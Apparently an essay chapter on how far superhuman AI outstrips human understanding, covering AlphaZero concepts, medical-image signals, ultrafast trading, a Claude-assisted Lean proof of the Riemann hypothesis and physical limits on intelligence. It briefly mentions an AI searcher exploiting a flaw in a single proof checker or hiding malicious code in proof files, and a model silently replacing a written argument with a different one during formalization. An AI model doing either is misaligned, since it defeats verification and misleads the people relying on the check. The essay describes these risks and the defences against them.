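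The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. But players gain or lose whole puzzles, and the standard error can't be below about 0.3 with eight rises, three ties and two falls that make a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average is therefore at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero. A result that large is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much less decisive.

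A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's surprising moves from unrelated positions would have helped to show whether the players had learned more than to expect strange moves. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

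One puzzle illustrates what the players had missed. A grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king, which justified a detour that looks like a waste of time. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance.

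A strong player can easily follow each step once AlphaZero has shown it. The grandmasters lacked the ability to find the plan, but they gained part of that ability, since they found similar plans in new positions. It is harder to judge how well they understood the concept. Even the researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for it had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. People can apparently learn to use a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words, as children do with grammar.

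### Move 37 and human Go after AlphaGo

Schut and colleagues also cite a famous move in Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance that a person would play the move at about one in 10,000, but played it because its search indicated that it was strong. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

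Lee's one win depended on his 78th move in the fourth game, which AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. Such a low estimate shows that a move is unusual among people, but not that people can't find it. Move 37 is better evidence that habit had led experts to dismiss a good option than that the idea was beyond them, since professionals could study it afterwards and explain its purpose.

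In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried moves not seen in earlier games more often, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

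A program graded the moves, so "better" means closer to what a program would recommend. That is a reasonable standard when programs beat every human player. The study shows that professionals learned to play better moves in their own games, without a program's help. But the moves alone can't show how much of this came from understanding and how much from memory, because a player who copies a program's opening gets the same grade as one who knows why it works. The programs' lead has shrunk, but the top ones still beat the professionals easily.

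### Signals in medical images

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular organism can perceive it and act on it. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a branch until it smells a chemical from a mammal's skin, then drops and uses warmth and touch to find a place to bite. It responds to little else in the forest. Two animals in the same place can therefore live in different worlds, and neither can directly perceive what the other responds to.

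Scholars disagree about whether a machine can have an Umwelt. Murdeshwar's essay for a 2022 lecture course at the University of Tartu contrasts two answers. Claus Emmeche ties an Umwelt to the self-organising flexibility of living things and doubts that robots have one. Tessa Leach extends the idea to any object on which the environment makes an impression. Comparing what people and machines can reach only requires knowing which signals each can detect and act on, whether or not the machine experiences anything.

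A machine may respond to signals its designers never had in mind. Murdeshwar recounts that the light-seeking robot "tortoises" Grey Walter built in the mid-20th century seemed drawn to women's legs, possibly because nylon stockings reflected light. An observer who thought only about legs would have had trouble explaining this behavior.

Eye doctors examine photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease, but they had no way to tell from them whether a patient was a man or a woman. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a network on data from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. It could also estimate a patient's age with an average error of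 about three and a quarter years.

The doctors saw the same retinal photographs as the network, so better sensors cannot explain why only the network could tell a patient's sex from them. The network had far more labelled examples than any doctor sees in a career, and it had found a pattern spread across the image that no one had thought to look for. Anyone could check its answers against the patients' records. This is a clear case of access that brings almost no power, because nobody needs a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex.

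Later work recovered part of the missing knowledge. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, trained their own network to tell male from female retinas and used images of what influenced it to draw up 14 hypotheses about how the two differ. Five held up when tested on separate sets of photographs. Male eyes had, for example, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance beforehand, and their scores improved significantly. The doctors gained some of the network's ability and a partial understanding of what it used.

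AI's performance on X-rays has proved harder to explain. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays from several datasets, the networks ranked pairs of patients correctly between 91% and 99% of the time, although radiologists know of no sign in an X-ray that reveals race. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone ranked pairs correctly only 55% of the time and the distribution of diseases only 61%, where chance would give 50%. The networks still did well after filtering had removed so much detail that a person could no longer recognize some of the images as X-rays.

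The way hospitals take X-rays partly explains how networks can predict a patient's race from them. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing an image affected the networks' predictions. Adjusting for these settings also reduced a bias in which diagnostic networks missed disease more often in some racial groups. Part of what the networks detected was therefore how clinics had imaged different patients, rather than anything about the patients' bodies.

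People can check the network's predictions of race but can't make them from the image themselves, and they only partly understand the signal. This matters more than it does for predicting sex from retinal images, because a network trained to diagnose disease could use race as a shortcut, and a radiologist looking at the same image would not notice.

### Trading faster than anyone can react

Speed gives machines an advantage even without new concepts or new signals. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in US share prices that ended before a person could have responded. They counted an event as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They applied the same thresholds to price rises to identify upward spikes.

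They found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day on average across the market. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds. They cite an estimate that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react.

Johnson and colleagues also found that the distribution of event sizes changed near these limits. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial data in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed rule. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They interpreted this as a transition from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

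Their explanation is a model of crowding. Each of N traders watches the last m price moves and picks among simple strategies based on them. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

Very fast algorithms only have time to use a short history, so m is small. With 100 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, η is 0.16, and about six traders share each strategy on average. They buy or sell together without coordinating, and the price jumps. With m = 9, there are 1,024 strategies, η is about 10, and crowds are rare. When traders crowd, price swings grow in proportion to N, so ten times as many traders produce swings ten times as large. Without crowding, swings grow roughly with the square root of N, so the same increase in traders makes them only about three times as large. In the University of Miami's announcement, *Researchers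 find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called such a crowd a "cyber mob".

On this account, the fast machines cause trouble because they are simple, and newer evidence about their design fits that. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, studied a European futures market from January to August 2025. The fastest traders there aim to react in less than a microsecond (a millionth of a second), about a million times faster than a person who takes one second to react. They use special chips that can't run complex algorithms and only apply simple rules, such as checking whether a price has passed some threshold.

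### What causes the sudden jumps

Price records do not identify who traded, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations might fit their data. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues tested one such explanation in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), using 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. If fast algorithms drive a crash by reacting to one another, the price should move in many small steps. But in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and in more than 40% of events one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold by itself. A person could have placed such an order. The data recorded times only to the second, which limits what the study can show about the sequence of events.

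Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with much finer timing for two later years, using 100 heavily traded US shares in each. They counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events, 492, happened on one day in January, during a rush of buying that forced traders who had bet on falling prices to buy as well, so the rise does not by itself show that markets have become less stable. Events clustered near the start and end of the main trading session, when there are few standing offers to buy or sell. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a brief shortage of such offers after traders cancel them, and that interactions among fast traders do not appear to be responsible.

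Studies of who trades during the jumps suggest that fast traders play a smaller but still harmful part. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency firms trigger the shocks, but found that these firms worsen them by trading in the same direction. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, likewise found that these firms take up offers when the market most needs them, while slower traders buy at the reduced price. In a study of large British shares by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, the firms that appeared to drive the extreme moves were mainly ones that trade on behalf of clients. It therefore seems doubtful that the all-machine phase explains what causes most of these events, though Johnson's observation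 that they end before anyone can step in still holds.

In fast markets, people cannot act while it still matters, but they can find and check the events afterwards from the records. After the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes, exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day. Better data has improved understanding of such events, though researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The speed advantage is not exclusive to AI. Anyone who can pay for similar chips and a place near the exchange's computers can have it, so the gap is mainly between firms with fast machines and everyone else.

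*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes two ways exchanges can reduce this gap by changing their rules. In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval and fills them together at one price, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no benefit. The US exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Both rules can reduce the advantage of faster machines over slower ones, but the IEX delay is too short for a person to act. The grandmaster's 650 milliseconds is more than 1,800 times as long.

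Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions at intervals a person could follow, every 25 seconds in 2010 and every 5 seconds by 2014. It switched to continuous trading in 2020. According to the research Aldridge reviews, prices for small and medium-sized companies then became more accurate and their shares easier to trade, but faster traders captured more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more.

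## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Computers could check the proof within a day, but nobody could yet follow it. This is the clearest case so far of people establishing a result without understanding it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from certain known "trivial" zeros. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. Under the hypothesis,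 the error in the estimate for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. The release consisted of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines written in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and it had no readable paper. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish. Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), he said three days later that the number was a joke. He also admitted that the code was full of junk, though it compiled. He had not yet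 mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

People working without AI had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years. On the day of the release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. But within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

An expert guided Claude through months of repeated work to find the proof, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The paper contrasts this with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

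*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces parts of Alpöge's announcement that describe how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge hoped to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". For instance, Claude suggested handling a sum over primes up to X by repeating one construction about √X times in a chain, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline lists advances from 6 October to 16 November.

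An expert and an AI working together were therefore able to find the proof. We can't infer from this whether Claude could have found it alone. Only an attempt without an expert could show that.

It is also unclear how much of the proof would seem strange to a mathematician who had time to read it. The neuroscientist Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls two forecasts by the mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026 Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October he said it was still beyond AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Very few people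 know all of that well, so breadth may have been much of Claude's advantage. If so, the proof is hard to follow more because of its length and range than because it uses concepts that human minds cannot form.

### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually skip steps in a paper that other experts can fill in, but in Lean they have to make every definition and inference explicit. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, for example, they start from the definition, which gives a = 2i and b = 2j for some whole numbers i and j. They then supply the number i + j and derive a + b = 2(i + j) from the rules of arithmetic. A small core program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. To leave a gap, an author has to mark it with the word "sorry" or add an axiom, and Lean can list both.

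Checking a proof with the kernel doesn't require understanding the argument's strategy, so even a proof far too long for people to read can be easy to check. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by that afternoon, and that an independent checker took about 28 minutes to accept the full proof. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

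A day after the release, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They certified four points, which match questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier for any AI-generated Lean proof:

1. **The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined.
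2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** An author could in principle change a definition so that the theorem only looked like the hypothesis. The community therefore wrote a file containing Mathlib's statement and nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
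4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

Agreement among several independent checkers is much stronger evidence than approval from one, because a powerful searcher might exploit a flaw in a single checker. The checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

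AI also helped check the proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This gives little reason to distrust the result, because the kernels, not Claude, determine whether the proof passes, and Rubinstein published the scripts so anyone can repeat the checks.

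### The part that people have to read

Computers can handle three of the four checks, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement were only that the nontrivial zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, a kernel would still accept a proof of it, although mathematicians have known that since the 1890s.

Fortunately, there is very little to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements of all five theorems in the release, which take up about twenty lines. In words, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if

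- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and
- s is different from 1,

then s has real part 1/2. Without the second condition the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

The third condition exists because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib's formula includes a division by zero at that point, which Lean defines as 0, so Mathlib's zeta function has the value (γ − log 4π)/2 there, or about −0.977 (γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577). The first formal version of the hypothesis left out this condition, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Since the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference.

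Experts had examined Mathlib's statement about zeta long before anyone had a proof of it, so whoever produced the proof could not easily have influenced it. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions are newer and come from the release itself. Mistakenly writing "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" in one of them would have allowed genuine counterexamples. The statement is therefore the weakest point of the verification, but also the part people can best inspect.

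### How the argument works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it.

The estimate concerns a weighted sum over primes and their powers up to x, minus the sum's expected size. If the hypothesis is true, the difference stays within a fixed multiple of √x. A zero with real part 0.6 would instead make it swing by an amount that grows like x^0.6. At x = 10^12, x^0.6 is about 16 times as large as √x, and the ratio keeps growing. The hard part of the proof shows that certain combinations of these differences stay below

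x^(1/2 + 9ε)

throughout arbitrarily late ranges of x, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as one likes. This part uses the long chain of constructions that Claude suggested. Each is a theta lift, a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another.

The next step uses analysis to show that a zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those ranges. The bound rules out that trace, so there are no zeros to the right. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on one side of the line with another on the opposite side, so there are none to the left either, and all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

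A reader can follow this outline without understanding why the hard estimate is true. Mathematicians were in roughly the same position after the first explanations, although they know the other two steps in detail.

### How quickly people recovered the argument

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it covers only the ordinary zeta function. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two supporting estimates that he proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so the guide doesn't prove the inequality itself. He identifies the facts he takes from the Lean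 code.

Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a shorter Lean version of the proof on 25 November. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and its "readable" edition has about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it. The five statements are identical to the original ones, but the new proof uses a different version of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland notes that some lower-level definitions differ between the two versions, and that Sutherland has not formally checked that they are equivalent. Each proof passed its own checks, so the only doubt this could raise is whether both prove exactly the same theorem.

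On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation uses an average of a sum over certain primes, and needs it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). Holtz states the remaining arithmetic bound in a simpler form but does not prove it.

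Two weeks after the release, people had made the analytic half of the proof much shorter and clearer, but the hard arithmetic half still existed in full only as code. They relied on AI at nearly every stage, so their progress is evidence that people can catch up with an AI's result with AI's help, but much weaker evidence of how fast they could do so alone.

### When the written proof is not the one the computer checked

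The use of AI to explain formal proofs brings a risk of its own. A written account and a Lean proof can reach the same theorem by different arguments, so a successful check of one does not show that the other is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The claim, which is true, is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof is deliberately wrong and factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given this argument and asked for the same proof in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was right.

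In another example, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct argument. This does less harm, but anyone who studied the written proof would still learn an argument that the computer had never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues found more serious mismatches between the written paper and the Lean version of a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The proof shows that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 because the two arguments add up different series, and it is weaker because it assumes more. The paper and the Lean code also use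 different formulas and reasoning to bound the effect of pressure.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, which the Lean code establishes. Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the written proof is wrong. They argue that experts still need to scrutinize it as usual, regardless of what the computer has accepted.

They also argue that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a method that always works, but it need not prevent a careful comparison of one paper with its code. GPT-6 Astra itself found the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 in under four minutes when they asked it to look for discrepancies in that lemma.

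Torres points out that the Riemann release had no written proof, so it avoided the problem of a mismatch. The guides people are now writing with AI could reintroduce that problem. If a guide contained an error in one step, the hypothesis would still be true, but readers would misunderstand why.

### "Digested" results

Mathematicians do more with a proof than check it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. All three involved Alpöge and had Lean proofs.

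| Result | What people had on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction | A proof written for people to read |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force on the fluid | A paper that people could technically read, with a broadly clear strategy but in need of proper writing |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

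Experts had expected the strategy used for Navier–Stokes. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Readers of the Riemann proof had no such familiar outline. Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest, but thought it would help that there was a human author to ask.

The ranking suggests that heavy use of AI does not by itself make a result hard to understand. Understanding also depends on whether readers already know the approach and how much work went into the writing.

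There may still be lasting harm. In a post on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that the answer itself would matter little to practical work such as weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already simulate fluids well. Much of such a problem's value lies in the methods people invent while trying to solve it, and they have less reason to invent them once they know the answer.

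### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a valid deduction that a machine can check without understanding it, while a proof in the intelligible sense consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. In the past the two nearly always came together, because nobody could produce an enormous valid deduction without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the deduction without that understanding. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a formal proof alone is only an answer, and that a real solution needs a proof in both senses.

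They accept that an intelligible but invalid argument is at least as bad, since an inspiring argument with gaps can block a field for years. Masullo's draft is an example of that danger, because people could read it but it did not prove the hypothesis.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a mathematician can in principle check an ordinary proof without taking anyone's word for it, while someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it relies on a computer and its software. However, anyone can rerun the check with a kernel of their choice, which requires much less trust than believing a colleague's report. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians in practice trust one another for results outside their expertise.

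Letovsky (2026), whose doctoral thesis was on how people and machines understand programs, answers similar complaints about OpenAI's proofs in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. He sees the complaints partly as goalpost moving, in which people decide, once a machine can do a task, that it never required real intelligence. That charge doesn't fit De Toffoli and Duede well, because the mathematician William Thurston was already arguing in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is understanding.

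Letovsky's other reply is more persuasive. He suggests that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter relative to a shared library of known concepts, and that people can often shorten a finished proof by naming its recurring patterns. On this view, a proof may be unintelligible only because nobody has done this yet. Sernau's rewriting, which removed more than 99% of the lines in five days, supports him. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the edition that Sernau calls readable is about four times as long as the compact one.

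An answer can also be useful without an explanation. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and proved that it never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. Anyone can now rely on the test without understanding why the hypothesis holds. So "empty" is too strong a word for the result, although De Toffoli and Duede are right that the code alone did not give mathematicians the understanding they wanted.

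Whether people gain that understanding will depend partly on how much attention they can spare. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) observes that as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, human brains limit how fast people can do it, however good AI becomes. The Riemann hypothesis is the most favourable case because its fame led many experts to drop other work and study the proof. Experts have to divide their remaining attention among OpenAI's 377 results from October. When Buzzard wrote on 12 November, many of those results had not yet undergone the strictest computer checks.

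## Limits on what greater intelligence can reach

Mathematicians can prove a theorem without a laboratory, and no outside event can make a valid proof fail. Results in medicine and engineering also depend on materials, measurements and other people's choices, so extra intelligence may help less in those fields than in mathematics.

The AI researcher François Chollet, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in his blog Noahpinion (2026), thinks intelligence has an optimum. Making a mind more intelligent, in his view, is like making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly round. He expects machines to have far more speed and memory than people, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from tools.

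AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes two ways a task can leave little room for AI to outperform people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. A task might be that hard because of physical law, chaos, the amount of computation required or the time that experiments take.

### Physical law

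Some laws set exact ceilings. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

1 − T_cold / T_hot

The maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends on the ratio of its hot and cold temperatures, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 600°C (873 kelvins) and surroundings at 25°C (298 kelvins), an engine can convert at most about 66% of the heat into work. The best coal-fired power stations already reach nearly 50%, so even a superintelligent engineer could not get one and a half times as much electricity from the same heat with steam at that temperature. But a turbine that runs on gas at 1,500°C has a limit of about 83%. As with chemical attempts to make gold, the limit applies to one method, and a more intelligent agent may choose another.

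The speed of light is a harder limit to avoid. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so no controller on Earth could react in time to steady a rover as it began to slip. An AI could still send a capable program to Mars in advance to react on the spot.

### Chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every day. After t days it is

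e(t) = e₀ · 2^t

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches L, it lasts log₂(L / e₀) days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log₂(1,000) days, or about ten, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only about twenty.

Limited measurement precision also limits forecasts. Suppose an error of one kilometre ruins the forecast. If instruments could locate everything to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the initial error would be 10^13 times smaller than a kilometre, and the forecast would last 43 days. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly precise measurement, so AI Impacts concludes that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence.

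Detailed weather forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. The atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors about single clouds grow faster than errors about whole storms. Forecasters can still predict averages, such as how much hotter July will be than January, but in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, so parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. But nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects what people decide. A con artist can also succeed by watching how a victim reacts and adjusting the story, without predicting the victim's every thought.

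Similarly, an agent can often steer a system that it cannot predict. A pinball player can't predict where the ball will be ten bounces from now, but a good player keeps it within reach of the flippers. In the example above, an agent that located the system to within one metre every day, and pushed it back on course, would keep the error to about two metres indefinitely. Without corrections, the error would pass a kilometre after ten days. Chaos can even let an agent steer with little effort, because a small push now has a large effect later. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send a satellite to a comet with the little fuel it had left.

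Steering a system requires constant contact with it and corrections that arrive faster than errors grow. Steering fails if someone cuts the connection, and it is much harder against opponents who make their own corrections. But an agent's reach is the range of results it can bring about, so limits on prediction restrict that reach less than they first seem to.

### Infeasible computation

Some problems have a definite answer and involve no randomness, but finding the answer takes too many steps. If a problem with n yes-or-no choices needs 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

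A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A computer in deep space that tried every key, and erased only one bit for each, would need more energy than 20 billion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid using that energy, but it would still need time to try the keys. A quantum computer would need only about 2^128 steps, which would still take about ten billion trillion years at a billion steps a second.

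These figures apply only to trying keys one by one. An intruder might find a flaw in the cipher, or get the key from someone who has it.

Persuasion may require an infeasible amount of computation. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a mathematical problem and proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a generally fast method. A persuader choosing which of 40 facts to include, for example, has about a trillion possible messages. Adopting a message that someone else has found is easy by comparison.

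Wojtowicz's proof that persuasion is NP-hard concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through many points is also NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. A persuader needs only a message that works, not the best possible one. The proof therefore makes perfect persuasion implausible but doesn't show how far an AI could surpass a good human persuader.

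### Knowledge that needs slow experiments

Reasoning alone cannot show whether a new drug prevents heart attacks over ten years. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but "doesn't produce new facts".

If a research programme takes H years of thinking and W years of waiting for results, a mind that thinks s times faster completes it in

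H / s + W

years. With four years of thinking and six of waiting, a mind a thousand times faster would cut the thinking to about a day and a half. The programme would still take six years, so it would finish only about 1.7 times sooner.

A better researcher can also shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once. Old data may hold facts that nobody has noticed, too. Eye doctors had looked at retinal photographs for decades before a neural network could identify a patient's sex from them. Sosin's claim therefore holds for facts that no existing data contain, but it is less restrictive than it sounds.

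Smith suggests that AI could learn from work firms already do. If a refinery recorded everything its workers did, an AI could suggest many small changes and learn from each one. The AI could learn quickly if each trial took an hour, but this approach would help little if a trial took ten years.

He also proposes that some phenomena obey "cloud laws", regularities that machines can use but that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. His example is language, which AI models handle fluently although researchers never reduced it to simple rules. Economics or turbulence might be similar. But an AI can use a regularity only if there is enough data to reveal it. Language models learned from an enormous number of examples, whereas economists have records of only a few hundred recessions.

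### Comparing AI with people who use AI

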